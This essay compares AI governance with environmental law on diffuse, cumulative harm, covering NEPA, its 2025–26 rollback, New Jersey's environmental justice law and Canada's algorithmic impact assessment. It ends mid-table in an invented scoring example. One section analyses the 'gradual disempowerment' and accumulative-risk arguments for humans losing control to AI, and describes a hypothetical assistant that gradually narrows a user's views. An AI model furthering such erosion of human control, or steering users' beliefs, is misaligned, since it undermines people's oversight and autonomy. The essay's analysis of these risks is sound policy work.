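# What AI governance can learn from environmental law about diffuse, cumulative harm

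## Small harms that add up, and the gradual loss of human control

Environmental law is the set of rules governments use to limit damage to air, water, land and wildlife. Lawmakers learned early that a river can lose its fish even when nobody breaks a rule, because farms, sewage works, roads and building sites each have permission to add a little pollution. Such damage is called diffuse harm. It has many sources and many victims, so no single act or injury stands out. Lawyers and ecologists use the term "cumulative effects" for the combined result of past, present and expected actions on one thing, whoever carries them out.

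AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and company rules for artificial intelligence, has mostly dealt with specific harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that explains how to make a poison. Some researchers worry about a slower process, in which thousands of sensible decisions to let AI do a job could leave people with little influence over their own economies, governments and culture. If they are right, the harm builds up as pollution does, and lawmakers can draw on more than fifty years of successes and failures in regulating pollution. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on why diffuse harm is so hard to regulate and on what the AI harm is supposed to be.

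### Why lawsuits miss diffuse harm

A lawsuit for damages works best when one wrongdoer has harmed one victim through a single chain of causes. If a tannery's waste seeps into a neighbour's well, the neighbour can find the tannery, test the water and show a court the medical bills. A lawsuit is harder to bring when the pollution comes from four hundred septic tanks around a lake. Each owner can truthfully say that the lake would look the same without their tank. No swimmer has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer, and chemists can't tell the court whose nitrogen fed which algae.

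AI also causes harm of this kind. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, identifies three harms from a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. A person who faces discrimination because of the system's errors suffers individual harm. The people of colour whom the system scans suffer collective harm, which is the sum of the individual harms. Societal harm is damage to an interest held by society as a whole, in this case the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, so it also affects people the system has never scanned. The victims in her other examples are less obvious. A campaign that profiles voters and manipulates them individually also damages the election for everyone it never contacted. An official who approves an AI system's decision on a benefit claim without the knowledge to assess it weakens the rule of law, even if the decision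 is correct.

Smuha names three obstacles to private lawsuits over such practices. The knowledge gap problem is that people rarely learn that an AI system has harmed them, and could hardly prove the causal link if they did. The threshold problem is that each person's loss looks too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The egocentrism problem is that people who consent to a practice for personal gain seem to waive the right that they, or anyone acting for them, could have relied on. Consent also fails to protect other people, because a company can use one willing person's data to target someone who never agreed.

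Societal harm tends to appear long after the system's use, which makes matters worse, and it usually comes from a practice that many organisations repeat. Responsibility is therefore spread across many parties, which ethicists call the problem of many hands. This can happen among the components of a single AI system, among the staff of the organisation that uses it, and across a network of organisations with similar systems. Smuha does not count on lawsuits over individual rights as a general remedy, because courts typically still want proof of individual harm. Such suits do sometimes succeed on behalf of everyone, as in the Dutch Urgenda climate case of 2019.

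Smuha turns to environmental law because pollution has these features too. It can take years to show, one discharge can be nearly harmless, and a resident of the next city may neither know nor care. Legislators responded by treating a clean environment as an interest of society, which public bodies should protect whether or not any individual sues, and preferably before the damage occurs. Under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public rights in environmental matters, people can request environmental information without giving a reason, comment on planned projects and challenge unlawful decisions, all without showing that they were harmed themselves. Smuha draws on such models to propose measures for AI, including impact assessments and a public monitoring body. She does not call environmental law a perfect model, and she concedes that damage to the rule of law is harder to measure than an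 oil spill.

### What makes cumulative problems hard to regulate

The comparison with pollution offers little reassurance if regulators have failed to control pollution itself. In *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law*, Nelson (2025) gathers findings from psychology, ecology, ethics and economics on why they so often fail. She identifies five features of cumulative environmental problems: many different actors cause them, those actors do many different things, the science is complex and the effects are hard to predict, the effects build up over a long time, and several regulatory regimes apply at once. Each regime may deal with a single issue, such as water pollution or biodiversity, so there may be no regulator responsible for the combined harm.

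Nelson concludes that regulation has to perform four functions, which she calls conceptualization, information, intervention and coordination. Conceptualization means deciding what to protect and how much change to it people will accept. The protected thing, called the matter of concern, can be a river, a species or a people's relationship with a place. Scientific evidence can help people choose the limit, but the choice also depends on what they value. For example, how much change to a desert oasis is tolerable may depend on whether people value it as cultural heritage or as the home of an endangered fish.

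The information needed to manage cumulative harm is comparable data, collected over decades, on what is being protected and everything that affects it. Raw totals mislead, because withdrawing an amount of water that does little harm to a large river may be catastrophic for a small stream in a dry region. Firms often hold the data and treat them as trade secrets, and governments sometimes prefer not to know about the harm.

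The state can intervene by changing what contributors do or by repairing the damage itself. Human psychology makes regulation harder. People fear a flood more than a slow decline, and reporters cover a tanker spill heavily but pay little attention to the larger quantity of oil that ships discharge each year when cleaning their ballast tanks. Contributors who understand the total harm may still conclude that stopping alone would change nothing. Blame is also hard to assign, because ethicists usually tie it to causation, knowledge and intention, and the owner of one small source may meet none of these conditions. Nelson describes an alternative that would hold each contributor responsible in proportion to its ability to avoid the outcome, regardless of intent. Regulators who do act may stop too soon, because decision-makers tend to worry less after a first measure, even when the problem needs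 several.

Coordination links the agencies, levels of government and affected groups that have to carry out these functions. Nelson doubts that it will arise on its own, because the contributors are too numerous and too different to trust each other easily, and agencies keep to their own mandates. The functions also depend on each other. For example, an agency with excellent data on a shrinking fish stock can't protect it without the power to limit the catch.

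When change is slow, people also tend to take the present, already degraded condition as normal and measure later change against it. This is called a shifting baseline. It happens because younger people never saw the earlier state and older people forget it. Researchers have found the pattern among fishers in Indonesia, Mexico and Tanzania, and in studies of water in Alaska and wildlife in Bolivia. Each generation then objects only to the losses since its own youth, and the public comes to tolerate a total loss that it would have refused at the start. The obvious remedy is to keep comparable records over long periods, but someone still has to choose the starting year, and an earlier start makes the present look worse.

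### How people could lose control without a takeover

*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the hypothesis that replacing people with AI step by step could end human influence over the systems society depends on. This gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems never coordinate against people and their abilities never leap forward. Most writing on catastrophic AI risk instead imagines a sudden loss of control, in which a very capable system outwits its makers or many systems turn on people together.

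Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to run, and that need does much to protect human interests. An employer, for example, has to keep workers healthy and willing enough to turn up, whatever the employer thinks of them. Once AI does the job better or more cheaply, this reason to look after people disappears, leaving only votes and purchases to protect their interests.

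Firms that replace staff with more competitive machines can undercut firms that do not, so even reluctant employers face pressure to do the same. If wages shrink as a share of all income, households that live on wages have less to spend relative to everyone else, and their choices have less influence on what firms produce, even if output keeps growing.

Culture also depends on people, who have to live with the ideas they pass on. They write songs, argue and keep each other company, and Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to compete for all of these roles. Ideas could then spread because they hold attention or suit a system's owner, and fewer people would be in a position to refuse to spread them. Since culture helps form what people want, a change in who makes it would also change the preferences that markets and elections are supposed to express.

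Governments need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given citizens leverage. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to ensure they are represented. Even if it keeps its elections, ministers who rely on AI to advise them and to draft and apply the laws could have very little practical choice, despite keeping their full formal authority.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that losing influence in one domain will weaken people's ability to defend themselves in others. People could vote for laws that protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people have money to spend on lobbying and persuasion. Friendlier laws and attitudes speed up the replacement, which makes the companies richer and lets them spend more. AI also gives states new ways to influence what citizens believe, which makes joint resistance harder. The result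 would be an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe in itself. It could plausibly lead to extinction, because human flourishing takes a great deal of resources. Kulveit and colleagues know of no concrete and plausible plan to stop it. Getting each AI system to do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers and their customers face the same competition.

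This argument is based on incentives, and most of its steps are forecasts. The feedback between domains seems the most doubtful step. People start out with wealth, votes and cultural influence, and could use each to protect the others, in which case the feedback would help keep human control stable. The structure of the argument doesn't determine whether the feedback would preserve that control or erode it.

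Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. Her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, combines personalised propaganda, hacked household devices, pervasive surveillance and the loss of nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

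The society Kasirzadeh describes breaks down, whereas the one Kulveit and colleagues describe could run smoothly, with rising output and punctual trains, while people ceased to matter to how it ran. A regulator may be able to see a collapse coming from the smaller failures that precede it, but would have no such warning if the system kept running smoothly.

Harm may also begin to accumulate in ordinary conversation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, the assistant adapts to the explanations the user accepts, and other readings of the quarrel become harder to consider. The paper uses the term "trajectory neglect" for evaluators' underestimation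 of such harms when they concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A slow change includes no memorable event, and it is hard to attribute to the assistant because lonely people may seek out chatbots as well as become lonelier by using them. To measure the change, researchers must first choose an outcome, a duration and a baseline.

The evidence is still thin. Li and colleagues cite a three-week study in which repeated use of a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. They also cite a four-week randomised study in which the assigned kinds of chatbot use made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse, but the researchers had not randomised the amount of use, so the link may not be causal. Li and colleagues therefore present their mechanisms as hypotheses.

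### Whether losing relative power is a harm

Even if the process is real, it might leave people better off. Matthew Barnett made this objection in a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a forum post that announced the argument. Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, yet individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise own land, shares and businesses, trade with AI systems that have their own aims, and live well with legal protection, much as retired people now live without wages. Barnett added that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case human dominance would be a poor measure of a good future.

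David Duvenaud, who helped write the original paper, draws a different lesson from the same history. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet somehow mostly missed the new source of wealth. Kings who had begun with absolute power ended as figureheads. Britain's tax office still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it collects or where the money goes.

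This example supports each side only in part. English kings lost their power partly through civil war and deposition, so their decline was not simply gradual. But the objection relies heavily on property rights, which hold only as long as a state enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing else. People who lived entirely on what they owned would be in the pensioner's position, and they would depend on a state that no longer needed them for much.

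In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen also questioned whether humans were ever in control. He argued that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, but that societies hardly ever unite this way. AI systems in China and America seemed unlikely to collude either, and people were already copying a leading Chinese model for very small sums, so he expects wide ownership and lasting checks and balances. His point about ownership has some force, but his point about collusion mostly fails, because the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires only many separate decisions to replace people, not agreement among machines. The lone individual is also safe today partly because employers and governments need people in general, and the dispute is about whether they will continue to.

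*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, because people can be selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that society might deal with the problems as they emerge. That hope is reasonable for problems people can see emerging, but shifting baselines are a reason to doubt that people would notice a gradual loss of control.

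### Two hundred small delegations

An invented example shows how small, unnoticed steps can add up. Officials in a city's benefits office make every decision, including who qualifies, how much they receive, whom to investigate, and which appeals to grant. The office then starts to delegate decisions to AI, and each delegation removes 0.5% of the decisions that people still make. As a safeguard, the city treats any delegation that removes 1% or more as significant and requires a full review, but it lets smaller ones through. Lawyers call this kind of rule a de minimis exemption because it excuses contributions too small to matter.

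After *n* delegations, humans still make 0.995ⁿ of the original decisions. That share is about 61% after 100 delegations, falls below half at the 139th, and is about 37% after 200. By then, the office has passed its test 200 times and handed over about 63% of its decisions without ever holding a review.

At ten delegations a year, this takes two decades. An official who arrives halfway through finds people making 61% of the original decisions and assumes that is normal. By the end, human decisions have fallen by 39% from the level she first saw, and she did not witness the equal proportional fall before she arrived. A fixed baseline alone would not have helped. The first delegation removes 0.5% of the original decisions and the two-hundredth only 0.18%, so anyone who compares each step separately with the starting point will find the steps getting smaller.

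The share of decisions officials make is a crude measure of their control and doesn't measure welfare. If the AI handles claims faster and more fairly, claimants gain. Officials may still be running the office if the remaining 37% of decisions includes the eligibility rules and final appeals, but not if it consists of routine tasks such as ordering stationery. The safeguard never led anyone to check which decisions remained. If the city had measured the total loss from the starting point, it would have found a loss of just under 1% after two delegations and about 1.5% after three, and the third would have gone to review.

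## US environmental impact statements and the duty to count cumulative effects

For most of the past fifty years, federal agencies in the United States had to consider cumulative environmental effects before approving a project, a kind of duty that nobody in the invented benefits office had. The government dismantled much of this duty in 2025 and 2026. It grew out of the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. NEPA requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a project before deciding whether to build, fund or approve it. Concern about small steps was part of the case for the law from the start. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a later White House handbook, complained to Congress that Americans were making important decisions about their environment in "small but steady increments" and dealing with problems only once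 they had become crises.

Lawyers call a study of this kind an environmental impact assessment. Many countries have copied the idea, and it influenced the AI assessments that Canada and the European Union require.

### How a review works

NEPA applies when an agency proposes a "major Federal action" that could significantly affect the environment. Approving a private company's pipeline counts as a federal action, but building a shopping centre usually doesn't if it needs no federal permit, money or land, even if it brings a lot of traffic.

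The agency then decides how closely to examine the action's effects. For types of action that normally do no significant damage, such as routine building maintenance, it can rely on a categorical exclusion and write almost nothing. If it doesn't know whether the damage will be significant, it prepares a fairly short environmental assessment, which leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to a full environmental impact statement. If it expects significant damage from the beginning, it goes straight to the full statement.

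The Supreme Court opinion that ended a dispute over a proposed Utah railway, reproduced by FindLaw, describes each step of the railway's environmental review. In 2020 a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, for permission to build 88 miles of track. The line would carry crude oil out of the remote Uinta Basin, where producers had to send it over mountain roads in heated tanker trucks. The Board published a draft impact statement in October 2020, held six public meetings and collected more than 1,900 comments. The final statement, published in August 2021, was more than 3,600 pages long. It compared alternative routes and examined the effects on wetlands, recreation, air quality and local wildlife, including the greater sage-grouse. The Board approved the railway in December 2021, after concluding that the transport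 and economic benefits outweighed the environmental damage.

Opponents can then sue, and enforcement of NEPA has depended largely on such lawsuits. Judges ask whether the agency acted arbitrarily or failed to take a "hard look" at the effects. A court that finds a serious gap in the analysis can cancel the approval and send the matter back to the agency, which may then fill the gap and approve the same project again.

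NEPA imposes a procedural duty, meaning a duty to study, publish or consult that does not dictate the decision. Unlike the Endangered Species Act, it does not forbid any particular result. An agency can report that a dam will wipe out a run of salmon and then approve the dam, if no other law prevents it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor has described the impact statement as making the agency think about the consequences before it decides, and making it publicly accountable for the harm it chooses to tolerate. Both effects are real, but they work through embarrassment and politics, so an agency that doesn't embarrass easily can go ahead despite a damning statement.

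### Adding up other people's actions

Congress said little in NEPA about what a statement must contain. The details came from judges and from the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House advisory body that NEPA created. In 1978 the Council issued regulations for the whole federal government. They defined a cumulative impact as the effect of a proposed action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whichever agency or person carries them out. The Council added that such an impact can come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

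This is close to a legal description of diffuse harm. An agency could no longer treat a project as harmless simply because the project's share of the harm was small. It also had to count what private firms and other governments were doing to the same river.

In 1997 the Council on Environmental Quality published a non-binding handbook on assessing these effects, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*. A cumulative assessment has to start from the matter of concern, which the handbook calls a resource, rather than from the project, as an ordinary assessment does. *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* (2005), from California's transport department, Caltrans, takes the same approach. After choosing the resource, the analyst sets the geographical boundaries and then the time frame. Both should suit the resource. A fish population's range,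 for example, rarely matches county boundaries. The analyst also needs a baseline.

The analyst next identifies which other actions to include. The Council recommended using a diagram of causes and effects for this. One example traces how changes in a stream bed affect the quality of spawning areas, and how that affects the size of the trout population. The analysis includes any other project that affects a link in that chain, even if it is nothing like the one under review. The analyst then estimates how the trout will respond to the combined change.

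A hypothetical stream shows how much these choices matter. Suppose it had 1,000 square metres of spawning gravel in 1980. Silt from a mine road and grazing has since buried 300 square metres, and a housing estate under construction is burying another 50. A federal agency is considering a forest road that would bury 20 more. The road would also make two timber sales possible, which would bury another 80. Biologists expect the trout to die out once 40% of the gravel is buried.

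The road alone destroys 2% of the original gravel, which almost anyone would call minor. Together with all the other losses, it brings the total to 450 square metres, or 45%, which is enough to wipe out the trout. But an analyst can make the loss look smaller without writing anything false. The road and the timber sales together remove about 15% of the 650 square metres that remain today. The full 450 square metres are 4.5% of the gravel in a river basin that has 10,000. And if the analyst leaves out the timber sales because someone else decides on them, the total loss is 37%, just under the limit.

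Agencies often analyzed cumulative effects badly or not at all. In 1999 guidance for its own reviewers, the Environmental Protection Agency observed that cumulative impacts were "not often fully addressed" in NEPA documents. It gave three causes: the impacts were complex, information about them was scarce, and agencies wanted to limit the scope of the analysis. More research could help with the first two, but agencies could still limit the scope because they had wide latitude in choosing the area, period and baseline. Practice improved somewhat from a low starting point after the 1997 handbook.

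### Kleppe and related proposals

The Supreme Court dealt with combined effects before the 1978 definition existed. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted the Interior Department to write one statement covering coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Court ruled that NEPA did not require a regional statement because there was no proposal for a regional plan, only proposals for local projects and a national programme.

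The justices nevertheless added that when several coal proposals with cumulative effects on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider their consequences together. Environmental lawyers have cited this rule ever since. The Court left agencies to decide how large the region is. Courts also came to forbid "segmentation", in which an agency divides one project into smaller ones so that each looks harmless.

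*Kleppe* therefore supports the view that the duty to consider combined effects comes from NEPA itself and would survive the loss of any regulation. But its central rule is narrow and applies to proposals pending before the same agency at the same time. Coal leases sometimes meet that condition, but two hundred delegations to AI spread over twenty years almost never would, nor would the decisions of thousands of separate employers.

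### The railway and its oil

The Utah railway case tested how far an agency must look beyond the project it is reviewing. The Board's staff had noted in their impact statement that the line would encourage more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but they did not fully analyse either. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the approval. The judges reasoned that these effects were foreseeable, since the railway was meant to carry oil, and that the Board could have prevented them by rejecting it.

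On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to SCOTUSblog's page on the case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, which four other justices joined. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote a separate opinion, which two others joined, and Justice Neil Gorsuch took no part.

The first of Kavanaugh's two reasons was deference to agencies. He wrote that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", so judges should accept an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an impact statement as long as they are reasonable. Even if the statement is flawed, a court need not overturn the approval unless there is reason to think a better statement might have changed the agency's decision.

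The second reason was that oil wells and refineries are separate projects from the railway. Congress had told agencies to study the "proposed action", which here meant 88 miles of track. Other people would build the wells and refineries, and other agencies would regulate them. In Kavanaugh's view, this separation breaks the chain of legal causation, even if a well is foreseeable and would never have existed without the railway. Pollution from the project itself still counts when it travels far or appears late, as when run-off from a building site kills fish many miles downstream. He also accepted that some neighbouring projects may be so closely connected that an agency has to consider them together.

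Sotomayor reached the same result on narrower grounds. She concluded that the law governing the Board would not let it refuse a railway because of what customers do with the freight. Railways must carry any lawful goods on reasonable request, and the Board has to presume in favour of new lines. Studying effects that the Board could not act on would therefore have served no purpose. She objected that the majority had relied largely on policy. Her reasoning preserves more of the duty, because an agency that can refuse a project over distant harm would still need a good reason to ignore that harm.

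The Board had estimated that the extra oil could cause emissions equal to between 0.04% and 0.1% of the global total. Sotomayor noted that Sweden and Ireland each emit about 0.1%. A permit for a single oil well would account for only a tiny part of that amount, and the agency that supervises a refinery in Louisiana has no reason to consider a railway in Utah. The review of the railway was one of the few points at which anyone could have considered the total. One Board member, Oberman, had dissented for roughly this reason and argued that the Board did have the power to say no.

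Kranz and Perls (2025) point out in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* that the Court's majority assumed other agencies would examine the drilling and refining in their own reviews, but offered no evidence for this and did not consider how many of those projects might be exempt. They also expect it will be hard to tell a legitimate "separate project" from unlawful segmentation. Even if every agency does its job and publishes an accurate study of its own part, nobody would have to publish a study of the combined effects.

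Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition*, however, reads the ruling as only a modest extension of earlier cases, made in an easy case involving an agency with unusually little power. Agencies that manage public land have wider mandates, and they can't describe the land's present state accurately without counting what others have done to it. On this reading, courts could still require cumulative analysis where an agency needs it to make a reasonable decision. I find that plausible as law, but it relies heavily on judges whom the Supreme Court has just told to defer to agencies.

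### The rules disappear

Agencies could still study more than the Court required, but the Trump administration was already removing the rules under which they had to do so. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality published an interim rule withdrawing all its NEPA regulations, including the definition of cumulative effects. It made the withdrawal final on 8 January 2026.

In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the Council concluded that it no longer had the legal authority to keep the regulations. It explained that its power to bind other agencies had come from an order President Carter issued in 1977, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council expressly declined to reconsider the merits of the regulations. It received about 108,000 public comments, most of them form letters, and did not change its decision.

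In 1989 the chairman of the Council on Environmental Quality, Alan Hill, asked Congress for clear statutory power to regulate, warning that rules based only on a president's order were always open to challenge. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 and copied parts of the regulations into the Act, but did not grant that power. The Act now tells agencies to study the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of their proposals. Congress left out the 1978 sentence about individually minor actions, so the provision that dealt most directly with diffuse harm had some of the weakest legal support.

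Individual agencies then began to rescind or revise their own NEPA rules. The Council had told them in guidance to avoid the concept of "cumulative" effects when they rewrote their procedures. In July 2025 seven departments and agencies published changes, and Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026) records that several replaced regulations with non-binding guidance. The Interior Department issued its final rule in February 2026. According to Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026), the rule rescinded over 80% of the department's NEPA regulations, including the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts. Interior's NEPA policies are now in a handbook on its website. The department manages much of the grazing land in the West, and the Council's 1997 handbook had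 included rangeland damage from many separate grazing permits among its standard examples of a cumulative effect.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, went further on 18 June 2026 in an order on a fairly small project. The $239 million project involved 3.9 miles of new pipe and three compressor upgrades in the Appalachian gas fields (Landry, *FERC advances three gas pipeline projects*). FERC's staff had included a section on cumulative effects, and the commissioners agreed with its substance but declared that a separate analysis of this kind "exceeds what NEPA requires" (quoted in Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *FERC Determined NEPA Does Not Require a Cumulative Impacts Analysis*, 2026). Laura Swett, who chairs the commission, told its monthly meeting that FERC would stop wasting staff and applicants' time and money on work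 the law did not demand (Anchondo and Farah, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*, 2026).

It is not yet clear how much will change in practice. Commissioner Chang argued in a concurrence that the passage was a side remark with no binding force, and that FERC must still judge each project against the real conditions around it. A small increase in air pollution may matter a great deal to people who already breathe a lot of it. FERC has dropped the label before while keeping some of the work. From 2020 to 2022, when an earlier version of the federal rules omitted the term, its staff described much the same nearby projects under the heading of trends and planned activities. If they do so again, the main change may be the loss of a section heading. If "separate projects" drop out of the analysis, each compressor station's emissions will look small compared with what everyone else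 has already put into the atmosphere.

### Delay, cost and lawsuits

Supporters of the retreat say NEPA had become a way to block projects. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which campaigns for limits on regulation, calculated that the Board had written about 41 pages of analysis for each mile of the Utah railway. An appeals court still found the analysis inadequate, and construction had not begun more than three years after the approval. *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction*, a Bloomberg Law article by two lawyers who represented a mining association in the case, cites a gold mine in Alaska that began production 17 years late because of NEPA delays and litigation. Kavanaugh observed that opponents had also used the law against wind farms, solar farms and geothermal wells. Agencies that fear a lawsuit write longer statements to protect themselves, which takes more time.

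A duty to count cumulative effects is especially exposed to this criticism because it has no natural limit. There is always another past action to count, or another future project that someone might have foreseen, so an opponent who wants delay can always find one that the agency missed.

Defenders of NEPA reply that the worst cases are rare. The Columbia analysis cites a review by John Ruple and Kayla Race of 1,499 federal court cases, which found that opponents litigated only one in 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013, and that the number of lawsuits was falling. Agencies win most of the cases that reach court. A study by David Adelman found that most federal energy projects either go through a streamlined review or avoid federal regulation entirely.

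These figures are better evidence than a list of mines that fared badly, but they don't settle the argument. The one in 450 is an average over decisions of every size, most of which nobody would bother to fight, so even if it is accurate, a large pipeline could still face a high chance of a lawsuit. A count of lawsuits also leaves out the work officials put into extra pages to avoid being sued. But none of the complaints shows that the cumulative part of a review causes most of the delay. The Utah statement, for example, ran to 3,600 pages even though it largely left out the drilling and refining.

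Cutting the analysis may not save time. Kranz and Perls expect that agencies that shorten their reviews and reduce public comment will face more lawsuits and other opposition, and that some projects may take longer than before. The Council called a similar warning speculative, and it is, because few courts have ruled on the new procedures. Lawyers following the FERC decision, including one from the firm Bracewell (2026), were also unsure whether it would invite new challenges. Farber (2026), in *What's Left of NEPA?*, judged that three years of changes had dramatically weakened the law and that advocates of faster permits still wanted to weaken it further.

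### A regulator that can refuse

All of these disputes concern what an agency must write down, but under New Jersey's Environmental Justice Law of 2020, accumulated pollution can determine the outcome of an application.

The law covers listed types of facility, including incinerators, landfills, large sewage works and major sources of air pollution, when a company wants to put one in an "overburdened community". A census block group counts as overburdened if at least 35% of its households have low incomes, at least 40% of its residents belong to a minority or a recognised tribe, or at least 40% of its households have limited English. The applicant must assess the environmental and health burdens that residents already bear, add those of the new facility, publish the result and hold a public hearing.

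The state's environment department then compares the combined burden with that of other communities. If a new facility would contribute to a total that is higher than elsewhere, the department must refuse the permit, unless the facility would serve a compelling public interest in that community. The incinerator's owner can't avoid refusal by showing that the incinerator would add only a small share of the total. Because the law treats the existing burden as a reason to refuse, a clean plant could be approved in a clean town but refused if it would sit beside four others.

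The law also has gaps. The department can impose conditions on expansions and renewals of existing plants but can't refuse them on these grounds, so much of the pollution that made the community overburdened can stay. The list of covered facilities leaves out many sources of pollution. Comparing a community with other places can stop pollution from piling up in Newark, but if every town in the state became dirtier at the same rate, no town would look worse than the others and nothing would trigger the test. Only a fixed limit on total pollution would address this problem, and the Dutch nitrogen rules are an attempt at one.

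A relative test might identify a city that had handed far more of its welfare decisions to machines than its neighbours had, but it would miss gradual disempowerment, in which every city, firm and ministry hands over decisions at about the same rate.

A copy of NEPA would do worse. Suppose each office in the invented city had to publish a study before every delegation to AI, counting the other offices' delegations as well as its own. The benefits office could answer, as the railway board did, that it has no authority over housing or the police, and the housing office could say the same about benefits. Even if an official added up all the delegations and found that people now made a third of the city's decisions, the office could publish that figure, approve the next delegation the same week, and still meet its procedural duty. A duty to study totals is weak when each agency answers only for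 its own project, and it will stay weak until someone who can see the total also has the power to refuse new projects.

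## Impact assessments for AI in Canada and Europe

In 2018, when American agencies still had to count cumulative effects, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* proposed a review for automated systems modeled partly on environmental reviews and partly on assessments of privacy and human rights. Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker wrote the report at the AI Now Institute, then part of New York University. They were worried about software that public agencies had begun to use in areas such as criminal justice and benefits.

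Under AI Now's plan, an agency would publish a list of its existing and proposed automated systems, assess each one for unfairness and other harms, and let outside researchers study the effects over time. The public could comment before the agency bought a new system, and could later challenge a poor assessment or a harmful use. For diffuse harm, the list of existing systems matters most, because nobody can add up what agencies have delegated to software without a record of it.

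In 2021, Smuha went further, proposing that compulsory assessments cover the interests of society as a whole, such as democracy and the rule of law, as well as individual rights. The public could respond, and a public body would gather its own information about AI's effects so that officials didn't have to rely on developers' accounts.

By then, Canada already required assessments of federal systems. The process includes self-assessment and publication, but it has no public comment period and barely addresses the interests that concerned Smuha.

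### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian officials consulted the privacy commissioner in 2018, held consultations in Toronto and Montreal, and launched the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* on 4 March 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The directive belongs to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the department that supports the cabinet committee overseeing the federal civil service.

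The directive applies to systems that make or help to make an "administrative decision", meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive binds about 97 federal institutions and covers systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, as well as older ones they have significantly changed. A system can fall under the directive even if it only summarises a file for the officer who decides. The directive does not cover software that calculates payments from a published formula, or AI that helps staff with research, drafting or policy decisions. The tax agency is exempt under its own statute.

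The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant, is responsible for the assessment. The Secretariat recommends a team with several kinds of expertise, and the department must consult its lawyers. The team completes an online questionnaire when it starts to design the system, and again before the system goes live. It then publishes the final result on the government's open data portal in English and French. It must review its answers whenever the system's functions or scope change, and also on a schedule that it largely sets itself.

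According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover such things as whether the system uses personal information, whether its reasoning is hard to explain, and how long a decision's effects could last. A project team earns mitigation points for consulting others, using good data, protecting privacy, recording each decision and providing a way to appeal.

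A team that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On the risk questions, not knowing therefore counts as the lowest risk, so a department that has studied its system carefully could end up with a higher risk score than one that hasn't.

The questions are also mostly about individuals. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives their full wording. Teams rate how a decision could affect individuals' rights, equality, dignity, privacy, autonomy, health and economic interests. They also rate its effect on the sustainability of an ecosystem, the only shared interest on the list. Teams describe any benefits they expect for Canadian society, but the tool has no matching question about damage to democracy or the rule of law.

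### Scoring a benefits system

In this invented example of how the scoring works, a department wants software to screen applications for a disability benefit. The software would read medical and income records, approve the clearest cases and send the rest to officers with a recommendation. The maximum scores in this table are real, but the department's scores are plausible guesses.

| Risk area | Maximum | Invented score | Main reasons for the score |
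|---|---:|---:|---|
| Project | 22 | 12 | Disabled applicants, close public scrutiny |
| System | 17 | 7 | An outside supplier |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 | Reasoning that is hard to explain |
| Decision | 8 | 2 | Effects on social assistance and economic interests |
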